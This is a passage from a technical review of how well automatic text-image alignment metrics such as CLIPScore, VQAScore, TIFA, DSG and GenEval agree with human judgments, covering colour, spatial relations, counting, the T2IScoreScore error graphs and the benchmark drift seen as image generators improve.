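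Most metrics that agree well with people on colour agree less well on shape, where the best result is only 0.52. *SANEval* (2026) tested an evaluator on newer generators, including GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4.0 Ultra, and found a correlation of just 0.21 between the evaluator's shape scores and people's ratings of individual images. The correlation may be low partly because of range restriction, if most of the images were good.

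Wiles and colleagues found that VQAScore and VNLI were strong on colour and shape in Gecko's skill-based prompts but weaker on compositional prompts. DSG did best on the compositional prompts, which they attribute to its graph of dependencies between questions. When run on Gemini Flash, the Gecko metric equalled or beat VQAScore and VNLI on every skill. The samples are small, averaging about 83 prompts per skill (1,000 prompts over 12 skills).

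### Relations

Correlations are lower for spatial relations. On 2D relations, VQAScore has the highest correlation at 0.53, well ahead of HPS in second at 0.41. On 3D relations, DSG is highest at 0.43, with HPS and BLIP-2 just behind at 0.42.

Kasaei and colleagues didn't include the metric that the benchmark's developers recommend for these categories. It uses an object detector, UniDet, which draws a box around each object it finds, and then applies a rule. With (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) as the centres of the two boxes, the first object counts as left of the second if

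x₁ < x₂, |x₁ − x₂| > |y₁ − y₂| and the boxes' overlap is below 0.1

where overlap means the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. According to the developers, this metric has a Spearman correlation of 0.51 on 2D relations and 0.43 on 3D relations, about the same as the best of the 12 metrics. A few lines of geometry did as well here as a vision-language model.

The geometry is crude, though. For "in front of", the metric estimates each object's depth and requires an overlap above 0.5, so a cat in front of a house fails because its box covers too little of the house's. Comparing centres also causes errors. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) tested metrics on a difficult subset of human-rated images and reports that VISOR, which also compares centres, had a Pearson correlation of 0.24 with the ratings, while the paper's own metric, which uses a probabilistic comparison instead,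 reached 0.58.

The results for actions are weak evidence of whether a metric can detect who is doing what to whom. Five of the six generators averaged at least 95% of the maximum rating, and the sixth, Composable Diffusion, averaged 81%. A metric could therefore get much of its correlation from recognising the minority of images that failed badly. CLIPScore has the highest Pearson correlation of all 12 metrics on actions, 0.65, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.44. This gap would be expected if a few extreme images raised the Pearson correlation.

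Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, built a test that isolates spatial relations much better. GPT-5 wrote prompts describing several objects and their positions, then rewrote each prompt with one to three relations changed. In one example from their training data, a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right burner swap places. For each pair of prompts, one of three recent models (Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage-2.1 or Seedream 4.0) generated both images. People checked that the first image matched the original prompt and that the second had a different layout, which left 365 pairs. A metric is correct on a pair if it scores the first image higher than the second against the original prompt, so random guessing would get 50%.

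| Metric | One relation changed | Two or three changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 43.3% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 43.9% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| VQAScore | 56.7% | 63.8% | 60.3% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.1% | 81.6% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
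| SpatialScore | 93.9% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

With 365 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 45% and 55%, and the three older preference-trained scorers are all in that range. Yet HPS and ImageReward had correlations of about 0.4 on 2D relations in the earlier test. The most likely explanation is missing objects. The older generators' images averaged only 1.5 to 2.3 out of 5 on 2D prompts, so many of them probably lacked an object, and a scorer could agree with people by giving those images lower scores. In the new pairs, both images normally contain every object and differ only in arrangement.

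Long prompts may also have hurt the scorers built on CLIP, which accepts at most 77 tokens. One training example that Tang and colleagues print has 74 words, and the only change is in its last sentence, where a bronze lantern and a blue one swap places. CLIP would probably cut off the words that distinguish the two images.

They made SpatialScore by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80,000 pairs built the same way with the same three generators. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about three pairs, on a test that suits it unusually well. The general-purpose models had a different advantage because they saw both images together, in both orders, and picked one, while the scorers rated each image alone.

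That advantage may be large. In *GenSpace* (2025), three annotators labelled images as correct, partially correct or incorrect on a range of spatial tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the images one at a time. It matched the annotators only 56% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three roughly equal groups. A specialised pipeline reached 76%. Half of those images came from editing tasks, and some tasks involved measured distances or another object's point of view, so the test was harder in other ways too. Still, a 95% success rate at choosing between two images does not guarantee that the same model can tell whether one image is correct.

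### Counting

On counting, TIFA leads by a small margin, with the five question-based metrics scoring between 0.44 and 0.53. CLIPScore scores 0.22. UniDet again equals the best of the question-based metrics, with 0.53 in the developers' own test. For a prompt with n kinds of object, UniDet gives 1/(2n) for each kind it finds and another 1/(2n) if the number of that kind is right. If the prompt asks for one cube and two balls, a picture with one cube and three balls therefore scores 0.75, as does a picture with one cube and nine balls.

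In *GenAI-Bench*, VQAScore with its usual backend is four to five points less accurate on counting than on attributes or relations, and its lead over PickScore falls from six or seven points to less than three. On counting prompts, people gave DeepFloyd-IF a higher average rating than SDXL, 3.2 to 3.0, but the average VQAScore was slightly higher for SDXL, 0.72 to 0.70.

The developers looked by hand at cases where VQAScore and the raters disagreed, and describe three kinds of failure:

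- **Large counts.** VQAScore copes reasonably well with a few objects but miscounts when there are many.
- **Small details.** It can overlook something that takes up only a small part of the image.
- **Ambiguous phrases.** It may take "two shoes" to mean two pairs of shoes, or "towards the left" to mean the swan's left when the prompt meant the viewer's.

They don't say how often each happens. They expect backends with higher image resolution and better language models to help, and replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with GPT-4o raised counting accuracy from 59.2% to 64.0%. But better vision wouldn't settle what "two shoes" means, because a careful person could read it either way.

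The failure on large counts also limits what we can conclude from the scores above. The sample counting prompts printed in *GenAI-Bench* specify at most five objects of any one kind. A metric could do well on prompts like these and still be useless for checking whether a picture shows twelve candles. For newer generators, *SANEval* reports a correlation of 0.24 on individual counting images, and its evaluator and the human raters disagreed about which generator was best at counting.

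### Scores that pile up near 1

Kasaei and colleagues also plotted the distribution of each metric's scores. CLIPScore and HPS scores mostly fell between 0.25 and 0.5, while those of all five question-based metrics, including VQAScore, clustered near 1. The researchers warn that this clustering makes it hard to tell the stronger candidates apart.

The problem is more serious for TIFA and DSG than for VQAScore or CLIPScore. TIFA and DSG count right answers, so many of their top scores are exact ties. VQAScore can give two good images 0.97 and 0.98 and still rank them correctly, and a narrow range doesn't by itself harm CLIPScore's rankings. Wiles and colleagues show four images for "A snake is on the elephant", with human ratings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 (converted from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale). DSG gave the first three a perfect score and the last 0.33. The Gecko metric, which uses probabilities,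 gave 0.98, 0.84, 0.73 and 0.26, the same order as the raters. This is a single example, but DSG could not have helped anyone choose among the first three images.

These different ranges make it harder to interpret the regression that Kasaei and colleagues ran on all 12 metrics together. PickScore gets by far the largest coefficient on colour, 2.47, despite a correlation of only 0.26. A metric whose scores barely vary needs a large coefficient to have any effect, and the researchers don't mention putting the scores on a common scale first.

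### Prompts, generators and backends

The studies agree that CLIPScore is poor at binding and counting, but they disagree about which skills are hardest. In Kasaei and colleagues' results, VQAScore does much better on colour (0.68) than on spatial relations (0.53 and 0.34), but in *GenAI-Bench* its accuracy on attributes and spatial relations is nearly the same. The results probably differ because *GenAI-Bench* tags each prompt with every skill it involves, more than three on average. A prompt about a silver spoon to the left of a golden fork counts towards both attributes and spatial relations, so the two accuracies are partly averages over the same images. *T2I-CompBench++* assigns each prompt to one category, which makes its differences between skills more informative.

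TIFA is the best metric for counting in one study but performs poorly on every skill in the study by Wiles and colleagues. They ran it with PaLM-2 and PaLI, a combination that also did badly on TIFA160, so the choice of models is the most likely explanation for the difference. Gecko's more varied counting prompts may also contribute.

The results for HPS are more puzzling. It leads on actions and comes second on 2D relations in one study, but it is last overall in *GenAI-Bench* and at chance on Tang and colleagues' pairs. The studies seem to have used different versions of HPS, and they used very different generators. Kasaei and colleagues used images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and from four methods built on Stable Diffusion 2, all from 2022 and 2023. One of the four, GORS, was trained on images that scored well on the benchmark's own metrics, so up to a sixth of the test images were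 optimised for those metrics.

The effect of the backend is the best established of the three, because *GenAI-Bench* varies the backend while keeping the prompts, images and formula the same. VQAScore's accuracy on spatial relations ranges from 59.2% with LLaVA-1.5 to 69.3% with GPT-4o, a wider gap than between VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 and PickScore. None of these studies isolates the effect of the generator in the same way, by having people rate old and new generators' images of the same prompts and testing the same metrics on each set, skill by skill.

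## Ordering images of one prompt by their number of errors

Most of the figures so far come from comparing images of different prompts, so part of a metric's agreement with human judgments can be due to recognising hard prompts. That doesn't help someone choose among several images of the same prompt. Saxon and colleagues built T2IScoreScore (TS2) to test metrics on images of a single prompt, using a count of errors instead of human ratings. CLIPScore, which does badly in most studies of human ratings, came close to the best question-based metrics on this test and beat most of them on real generator mistakes.

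### Graphs of accumulating errors

Each prompt in TS2 has a semantic error graph. Its nodes are groups of images that share the same errors. Each link leads from one group to another that has the same errors plus at least one more. One of the paper's examples has a prompt about a boy in a green shirt who poses with some fruit:

- **No errors:** the boy wears a green shirt and has fruit.
- **One error (fruit):** the shirt is green, but there is no fruit.
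- **One error (shirt):** there is fruit, but the shirt is blue.
- **Two errors:** the shirt is blue and there is no fruit.

Two paths, which Saxon and colleagues call walks, lead from the first group to the last, one through the missing fruit and the other through the blue shirt. A good metric should give a lower score at each step of a walk. The missing fruit and the blue shirt can score in either order, because no walk contains both.

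People could reasonably disagree about which of those two mistakes is worse, and five-point ratings depend on how each rater decides. But an image with both mistakes is worse than one with only one, whatever the rater's taste. TS2 only tests comparisons where one image has all of the other's errors and at least one more.

Metrics can favor one image over another when both have the same number of errors, a comparison that TS2 leaves out. For a prompt about a beach crowded with red and white umbrellas, all the metrics gave lower scores to images of umbrellas standing in water with no beach than to images of an empty beach with no umbrellas. Each image has one error, so this preference doesn't lower the metrics' results on TS2.

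People still have to judge what counts as an error and which images contain each one. Three people checked every graph. The paper's contribution statement suggests that they were its authors, and the paper gives no figure for how well they agreed.

### The 165 graphs

TS2 has 165 graphs and about 2,800 images. A graph has between 4 and 76 images, and the average is 17, compared with five images per prompt in TIFA160. Saxon and colleagues collected them in three ways:

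- **Errors made to order ("Synth").** They listed the things in a prompt, removed or changed some of them, and wrote a new prompt for each node. For "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", one of these was "a Christmas tree with lights". They then generated images from the new prompts and checked them by hand.
- **Natural photographs ("Nat").** They gathered similar stock photographs, worked out how these differed, and wrote a "prompt" that described one group of them correctly. The other photographs then counted as errors.
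- **Real generator mistakes ("Real").** They generated many images from a single prompt, labelled the errors in each one and arranged the images into a graph.

The generated images come from DALL-E 2, three early versions of Stable Diffusion, and SDXL. Judging by the paper's overall averages, about 111 graphs have deliberate errors, 26 have photographs, and 28 have real mistakes. The real mistakes are the most relevant to actual use, but the results on them rest on only about 28 prompts.

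The paper also reports 93,000 pairwise comparisons, but this seems to count every pair twice and every image once against itself. On the same basis, it gives TIFA160 4,000 comparisons, which is 160 prompts times 5², although five images make only ten distinct pairs. Counting each pair once gives 1,600 pairs for TIFA160 and about 45,000 for TS2.

### Ordering, separation and distance

The ordering score uses Spearman's correlation, ρ, computed on the images of each walk:

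ordering = average over all walks of −ρ(metric score, number of errors)

A perfect metric gives images lower scores as their errors increase, so the minus sign makes its result 1. If a metric gives every image in a walk the same score, ρ is undefined and counts as zero.

The table shows invented scores from four metrics for the walk through the missing fruit, with two images at the middle step. Two of the metrics use questions about the boy, the shirt and the fruit. The other two return continuous scores, as CLIPScore does.

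| Image | Errors | Questions, all answered correctly | Continuous, right order | Questions, one error missed | Continuous, A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: green shirt, fruit | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| B: green shirt, no fruit | 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| C: green shirt, no fruit | 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| D: blue shirt, no fruit | 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
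| **Ordering score** | | **1.00** | **0.95** | **0.83** | **0.63** |

The 0.95 is calculated from the images' ranks, from best to worst. The ranks by number of errors are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, because B and C share second and third place. The ranks by metric score are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average rank is 2.5 in both cases, so the differences from the average are −1.5, 0, 0 and 1.5 for the errors, and −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the scores. Multiplying each image's two differences and adding the products gives 4.5. The squared differences add up to 4.5 for the errors and 5 for the scores. The ordering score is therefore 4.5 / √(4.5 × 5), or 0.95.

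The separation score checks whether a metric gives different scores to neighbouring nodes. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

D = largest value of |F₁(s) − F₂(s)| over all scores s

where F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of each node's images that score s or less. Suppose that three images with no errors score 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27, and three with one error score 0.28, 0.25 and 0.24. At a score of 0.25, two thirds of the images with an error are already included but none of the correct ones, so D is 0.67. If the two groups didn't overlap at all, D would be 1.

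The distance score is the difference between the nodes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the metric's scores over all images in TS2. In this example the averages are 0.290 and 0.257, so if the standard deviation were 0.04, the distance would be about 0.83.

### CLIPScore against the question-based metrics

Saxon and colleagues ran both TIFA and DSG with six backends, one of them with two different instructions, making 14 question-based versions. They also tested ALIGNScore, which applies CLIPScore's formula to another embedding model. LLMScore uses a language model to compare the prompt with detailed captions of the image, and VIEScore uses a vision-language model to produce a number from 0 to 10. The table shows selected results, multiplied by 100.

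| Metric | Ordering, all graphs | Made to order | Photographs | Real mistakes | Separation, real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 | 90.3 |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 62.6 | 87.9 |
| TIFA (LLaVA-1.5) | 74.5 | 79.2 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 76.8 |
| TIFA (InstructBLIP) | 76.5 | 80.2 | 65.1 | 71.6 | 80.5 |
| TIFA (GPT-4V) | 77.9 | 83.6 | 61.6 | 69.5 | 73.7 |
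| DSG (mPLUG) | 70.4 | 74.6 | 65.3 | 58.4 | 75.1 |
| DSG (LLaVA-1.5) | 76.2 | 80.1 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| DSG (InstructBLIP) | 79.0 | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| DSG (GPT-4V) | 79.6 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| LLMScore EC | 48.8 | 50.2 | 36.2 | 54.4 | 77.3 |
| VIEScore (LLaVA-1.5) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 22.4 | 33.2 | 50.7 |

Across all graphs, ten of the 14 question-based versions order images better than CLIPScore. On real mistakes, only four do, and the best of them, DSG with GPT-4V, leads CLIPScore by just 3.7 points. CLIPScore also has the highest separation score on real mistakes.

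Question-based metrics are prone to giving the same score to images that differ by a single error. Suppose a prompt yields five questions, and the backend wrongly answers "no" to one of them for the faithful image but answers all five correctly for an image with one error. Both images then score four out of five. Saxon and colleagues show a similar case, in which CLIPScore separates two images and DSG with LLaVA-1.5 does not.

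It is unclear whether the main DSG results apply DSG's rule that a question fails if the question it depends on fails. The discussion of the ordering results suggests that they left the rule out, but this contradicts the caption of an appendix table that compares scores with and without it. Saxon and colleagues' project page, *T2IScoreScore (TS2)*, lists the other set of figures, in which DSG's overall ordering score with LLaVA-1.5 is 80.0 instead of 76.2. On real mistakes the score barely changes, from 70.0 to 69.6, so CLIPScore stays close behind.

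The question-based metrics have higher distance scores. DSG with GPT-4V reaches 110.2, meaning 1.1 standard deviations between neighbouring nodes, and CLIPScore reaches 89.7. The breakdown is hard to interpret because CLIPScore's figures for the three kinds of graph are 89.9, 92.5 and 95.1, all above 89.7, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts.

### A million times cheaper

By the paper's estimates, CLIPScore takes about 600 million arithmetic operations per image and DSG with GPT-4V about 860 trillion, roughly 1.4 million times as many. TIFA takes 224 trillion with an open backend and 1,660 trillion with GPT-4V. Saxon and colleagues had to rely on outside guesses about the size of OpenAI's models, so these figures are useful only as orders of magnitude.

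The difference in computation between DSG and CLIPScore is smaller for someone scoring many images of one prompt. The estimate for DSG is 140 trillion operations with any of the open backends, whether the model has 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Nearly all of that computation therefore comes from writing the questions with GPT-3, which a user needs to do only once per prompt. Under the paper's assumptions of two operations per parameter for each token and five questions of 15 tokens, answering the questions with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA takes about 2 trillion operations per image. CLIPScore still takes some 3,000 times less computation, which matters if a metric has to score every image during the training of a generator.

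Saxon and colleagues describe CLIPScore and ALIGNScore as Pareto-optimal in most cases, meaning that no other metric both uses less compute and performs better. This is weak evidence for CLIPScore's quality, because the metric that uses the least compute is always Pareto-optimal, however badly it performs.

### Whether the cheap metrics suffice

They conclude that metrics that need little compute, such as CLIPScore, are "sufficient or even preferable" for detecting objective errors in images of a fixed prompt. The evidence is strongest on real mistakes. On photographs, every question-based version beats CLIPScore except the two that use the weak backend Fuyu, and DSG with GPT-4V has the largest margin, almost 16 points. ALIGNScore does well on photographs but falls to 62.6 on real mistakes, below eight of the 14 question-based versions. Since ALIGNScore uses the same formula as CLIPScore,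 CLIPScore's good result on real mistakes is specific to its embedding model and may not extend to other metrics that need little compute.

The ranking on real mistakes is uncertain too, because it rests on only about 28 graphs. If the gap between two metrics varies from graph to graph with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap is 20/√28, or 3.8 points, which is about the same as DSG's lead over CLIPScore. So the test can't show whether DSG with GPT-4V is better than CLIPScore on real mistakes or the two are equally good. Over all 165 graphs, the same calculation gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so DSG's lead of 8.2 points is probably real.

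Saxon and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering score penalises continuous metrics. Images with the same number of errors are tied, and continuous metrics rarely produce ties. In the example above, the second metric made no mistakes and still got only 0.95. In general, the highest score such a metric can reach on a walk of n images is

√(1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (n³ − n))

where t is the number of images in each node. For a walk with two nodes of five images each, the limit is 0.87. Ties also protect question-based metrics when they miss an error. In the table, the metric that missed the absent fruit in image B got 0.83. A continuous metric that guessed the order of A and B would get 0.95 half the time and 0.63 the other half, an average of 0.79. So CLIPScore's ordering scores understate it somewhat, as the authors say.

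The separation score has the opposite bias, which the TS2 paper doesn't discuss. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ignores direction, so a metric that scores every faulty image above every correct one gets a perfect 1. The statistic is also high by chance when nodes are small. A continuous metric that returned random numbers would average 1 on nodes with one image each, 0.67 with two and 0.57 with three. TS2 has on average 3.4 images of a prompt with the same number of errors, so its nodes are often this small. Metrics with many tied scores don't get the same benefit. The statistic also depends little on getting the order right. On real mistakes, LLMScore EC separates nodes better than every version of DSG, even though its ordering score is far below that of DSG with GPT-4V. CLIPScore's lead on separation is therefore weak evidence for its quality.

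Giving every error equal weight doesn't affect the order of images along a walk, because each image keeps the errors of the one before and adds more. But the distance score rewards a large drop at every step, although a missing main subject ought to lower a score more than a shirt of the wrong colour. The paper also averages results across missing objects, wrong attributes, wrong actions and wrong arrangements without breaking them down by type, so a metric that detects only missing objects could do well if most of the errors are of that kind.

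Nobody measured how well people would do on the test, so it is hard to say whether an ordering score of 80 is good. The project page puts human performance near 100%. The paper more cautiously suggests that people might not do much better than the metrics if they simply rated each image, but would do well if told to count errors. However, the people who built the graphs had already counted the errors, so an error-counting test would partly measure whether others agree with them.

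The choice of metrics matters more. TS2 compared continuous metrics that need little compute with compute-heavy ones that return a limited set of values. It left out VQAScore, which is continuous and based on a vision-language model, and so would have had neither the ties of TIFA and DSG nor the fixed embeddings of CLIPScore. TS2 also left out the preference-trained scorers.

The paper also suggests that better backends would help little, describing the gain from replacing mPLUG with GPT-4V as less than 1% on real mistakes. But its table shows gains of 1.3 points for TIFA and 14.6 for DSG.

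A later test suggests that ordering could be improved. In *VisExMEM*, Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) tested their own metric on TS2. It splits the prompt into small claims, uses an object detector to find the relevant parts of the image, and has a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters judge each claim. The score is the average of the claims' probabilities, so ties are rare. They report that this metric had the highest ordering score of those tested on real mistakes and also separated nodes well. They plot the results without giving the values, so the size of its lead is unclear, and as with the earlier metrics, the developers ran the comparison themselves. The metric takes 8.9 seconds per image, including a written explanation, so the argument for faster metrics still applies.

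### Why CLIPScore does better here than against human ratings

TS2's fixed prompt partly explains CLIPScore's result, because differences in subject and style between prompts can't lower it. Roy and colleagues provide a comparison on CulturalFrames, a set of 3,577 images that people rated for how well they meet cultural expectations. CulturalFrames doesn't test composition, but it has several images per prompt.

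| Metric | Spearman correlation, all images | Pairwise accuracy within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.145 | 60.5% |
| VQAScore | 0.250 | 64.4% |
| VisExMEM (9 billion parameters) | 0.311 | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one overall score | 0.252 | 15.2% |

CLIPScore's correlation is little more than half of VQAScore's, but it is only four points less accurate at ordering images of the same prompt. For the last row, Roy and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model, to give each image one grade from a short list. It matched VQAScore's correlation but ordered few pairs correctly within a prompt, most likely because it gave many of the images the same grade.

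The kind of error matters too. CLIP is good at recognising which objects are in a picture, and many of the errors in TS2's examples are missing objects (the fruit, the umbrellas, the teddy bear). An image that lacks two of the prompt's objects is also likely to be further from the prompt than an image that lacks one. A bag-of-words model can order such images correctly without knowing which colour belongs to which object.

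It does much worse when the errors concern how things are related. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) tests CLIP with three descriptions of one image: a short correct one, the same one with a correct detail added, and the same one with an incorrect detail added. A model passes if it scores the correct addition highest and the incorrect one lowest. When the added detail was a relation, CLIP passed 11.8% of the time on one set of captions, compared with 16.7% expected from random ordering. This test varies the text instead of the image, but it uses the same cosine score.

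*CROC* (2025) tests metrics with pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as a red steam locomotive and a blue one, and with images generated from both. Roy and colleagues found that CLIPScore scored 69.8 and VQAScore 86.1 on its human-labelled part. They also used ProtoBias, a set of 600 examples that each pair a correct image with an incorrect but more typical one. CLIPScore scored the correct image higher in only 25% to 32% of cases, depending on the category, and VQAScore did so in 47% to 55%. All of these comparisons keep the prompt fixed or change it only slightly, so a fixed prompt alone doesn't make CLIPScore reliable.

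### From ordering to choosing

TS2 is closer to the task of choosing the best of several candidates than a pooled correlation is. A user who generates 20 images and keeps the highest-scoring one is comparing images of one prompt, often with small differences. The graphs of real mistakes also started with many images generated from one prompt.

But the ordering score gives credit for the whole sequence, so a metric can gain a lot by ranking images with one error above images with three. That doesn't help if the metric fails to rank an available faithful image first. In best-of-n selection, one badly overrated candidate is enough to lead to the wrong choice.

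Selection also requires some comparisons that TS2 deliberately leaves out. When a prompt is difficult, every candidate image may have at least one error. The metric then has to rank the image of the boy without fruit against the image of the boy in the blue shirt, and only human preference can determine which is better.

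## Rechecking agreement when image generators improve

A metric's measured agreement with people depends on which generators made the images they rated. TIFA160's images come from generators of 2021 and 2022, and *GenAI-Bench* has none from models newer than 2024. A metric that agreed well with people on those images can become unreliable on newer ones, even if nobody has trained a generator to score well on that metric. Kamath, Chang and colleagues call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2* (2025).

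A metric's agreement with human judgments can fall in two ways as generators improve. New generators produce images unlike those the metric's components were trained on, so the metric scores more of them incorrectly. They also make fewer and smaller mistakes, and a metric whose errors used to cancel out may then be wrong mostly in one direction. The best-documented case is GenEval, a 2023 benchmark (unrelated to *GenAI-Bench*) that developers still use to report progress.

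### GenEval and its validation in 2023

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) scores images with an object detector, Mask2Former, instead of a vision-language model. Its 553 short prompts follow templates and cover single objects, pairs of objects, counts from two to four, colours, positions and attribute binding. All the objects belong to the 80 categories of COCO, the dataset the detector was trained on.

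GenEval applies simple rules to the detector's outlines, much as the UniDet metric does with its boxes. For counting, the number of outlines must match the prompt. For position, object B is to the right of object A if

x_B > x_A + 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

where x is the centre of an object's box and w its width. For colour, GenEval cuts the object out, places it on a grey background and has CLIP choose among ten colours. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. A generator's score is the share of its images that pass, averaged over the six tasks.

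To validate GenEval, Ghosh and colleagues collected 1,200 images, 400 each from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator IF-XL and a search of web images. Five people annotated each image. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

GenEval agreed well with people, but this result depended on the images in two ways. First, Ghosh and colleagues chose the detector's settings using the same human ratings they tested it against. Raising its confidence threshold for counting from 0.3 to 0.9 increased kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, from 0.37 to 0.65. They cross-validated the choice, but only on images from the same three sources. Second, GenEval agreed with people on 95% of single-object images, but kappa was about zero because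 nearly all those images were correct. A metric that passed every image would have done just as well. As generators improve, the share of correct images on other tasks approaches this level too.

### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues used eight generators to make one image each for every GenEval prompt. Six of the generators had been trained to work with longer, rewritten prompts, so the researchers also used those six to make a second set of images from rewritten versions. This produced 14 sets of 553 images, and three people rated each image, for a total of 23,226 ratings. Raters answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that images that matched the prompt but had badly formed objects would not count as failures. The majority answer determined the result for each image, and all three raters agreed on 85% of the images.

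The table shows the results without rewriting. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Generator | Human score | GenEval score | Gap in points | Gap if error rates had stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
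| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 17.3 |

GenEval ranks Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people rank it first and well ahead of Bagel. With rewritten prompts, people passed 96.7% of Gemini's images, while GenEval passed only 82.1%. A developer relying on GenEval scores would think there was plenty of room for improvement when the benchmark was nearly solved. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) still reports GenEval scores but warns that a score below 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean the images are wrong.

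In one of the audit's examples, a detector's weakness caused no error until a generator could draw the requested object. For "toothbrush above a bus", the detector correctly found no toothbrush in the image from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Bagel's image did have a toothbrush in the right place, but the detector labelled it a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned to associate toothbrushes with bathrooms and hands, and birds with the sky.

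### What the 17.7 points measure

Kamath and colleagues call the 17.7% an "absolute error", but it is the difference between Gemini's score from human judges, 93.1, and its score from GenEval, 75.4. The share of images that GenEval misjudged may be larger, because wrongly accepted images offset wrongly rejected ones when the scores are subtracted. People failed only 6.9% of Gemini's images, so GenEval must have wrongly accepted at most 6.9% of the images and wrongly rejected between 17.7% and 24.6%.

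The growing gap also doesn't prove that the detector has become worse at judging single images. Let p be the share of images that people pass, a the share of faithful images that the metric wrongly rejects, and b the share of faulty images that it wrongly accepts. Then

gap = p × a − (1 − p) × b

Suppose that a is always 20% and b always 19%, values chosen to fit the oldest and newest generators. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, more than half the images are faulty, so wrong acceptances slightly outnumber wrong rejections. For Gemini, almost no images are faulty, so there are few wrong acceptances and the gap rises to 17.3 points. The table's last column shows that fixed error rates would produce a gap at least as large as the real one, give or take a point, for every generator. They would also produce about 80% agreement with people, not far below the 83% of 2023.

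The toothbrush example shows that unfamiliar images cause errors, but their contribution can't be calculated from the audit's net figures. The original study also leaves some doubt about how closely GenEval matched human judgments at the start. In 2023, GenEval already scored IF-XL 11 points lower than people did (0.61 against 0.72), as large a gap as Qwen-Image's in 2025. Compared with human scores, it rated Stable Diffusion 2.1 seven points too low in that study and 2.4 points too high in the audit. The two studies used different questions and samples of images, so part of a metric's apparent drift may come from differences in how the human judgments were collected.

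The cause makes little difference to someone comparing generators, because a gap of 10 points is much larger than the gains of 2 or 3 points that papers usually report. It matters more when choosing a fix. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompts with negation, uses a newer detector and reports a kappa of 0.72 with human labels on 600 recent images, compared with 0.66 between annotators. The detector did about as well as the best vision-language judge tested, so detectors can still work on current images if their components are up to date.

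### Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 replaces the prompts as well as the metric. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten objects, attributes, counts and relations, which Kamath and colleagues call atoms. "Two blue balls" has three atoms. People judged each atom separately, and the best generator got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts.

The new metric, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per element, as TIFA does, but writes the questions from templates, so none of the elements can go missing. It also keeps the probability that the backend gives to the correct answer, as Gecko does. With p₁ to p_N for these probabilities, there are two versions:

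Soft-TIFA AM = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_N) / N

Soft-TIFA GM = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of prompt elements that the image shows correctly. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to show whether the image matches the whole prompt, so one wrong element lowers it sharply. The table gives invented probabilities for three images for the prompt "two blue balls".

| Image | Balls? | Blue? | Two? | AM | GM |
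|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blue balls | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Three blue balls | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Blurred image, backend unsure | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The arithmetic mean can't distinguish the last two images. The geometric mean gives the miscounted picture a much lower score.

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the backend, Soft-TIFA GM has an AUC of 94.5% against people's verdicts on whole prompts, compared with 93.0% for Soft-TIFA AM, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. GM's lead over VQAScore comes mostly from images made with rewritten prompts (94.4% versus 90.5%), and is less than a point on the original prompts. With GPT-4o as the backend, VQAScore is slightly ahead (91.2% versus 90.6%).

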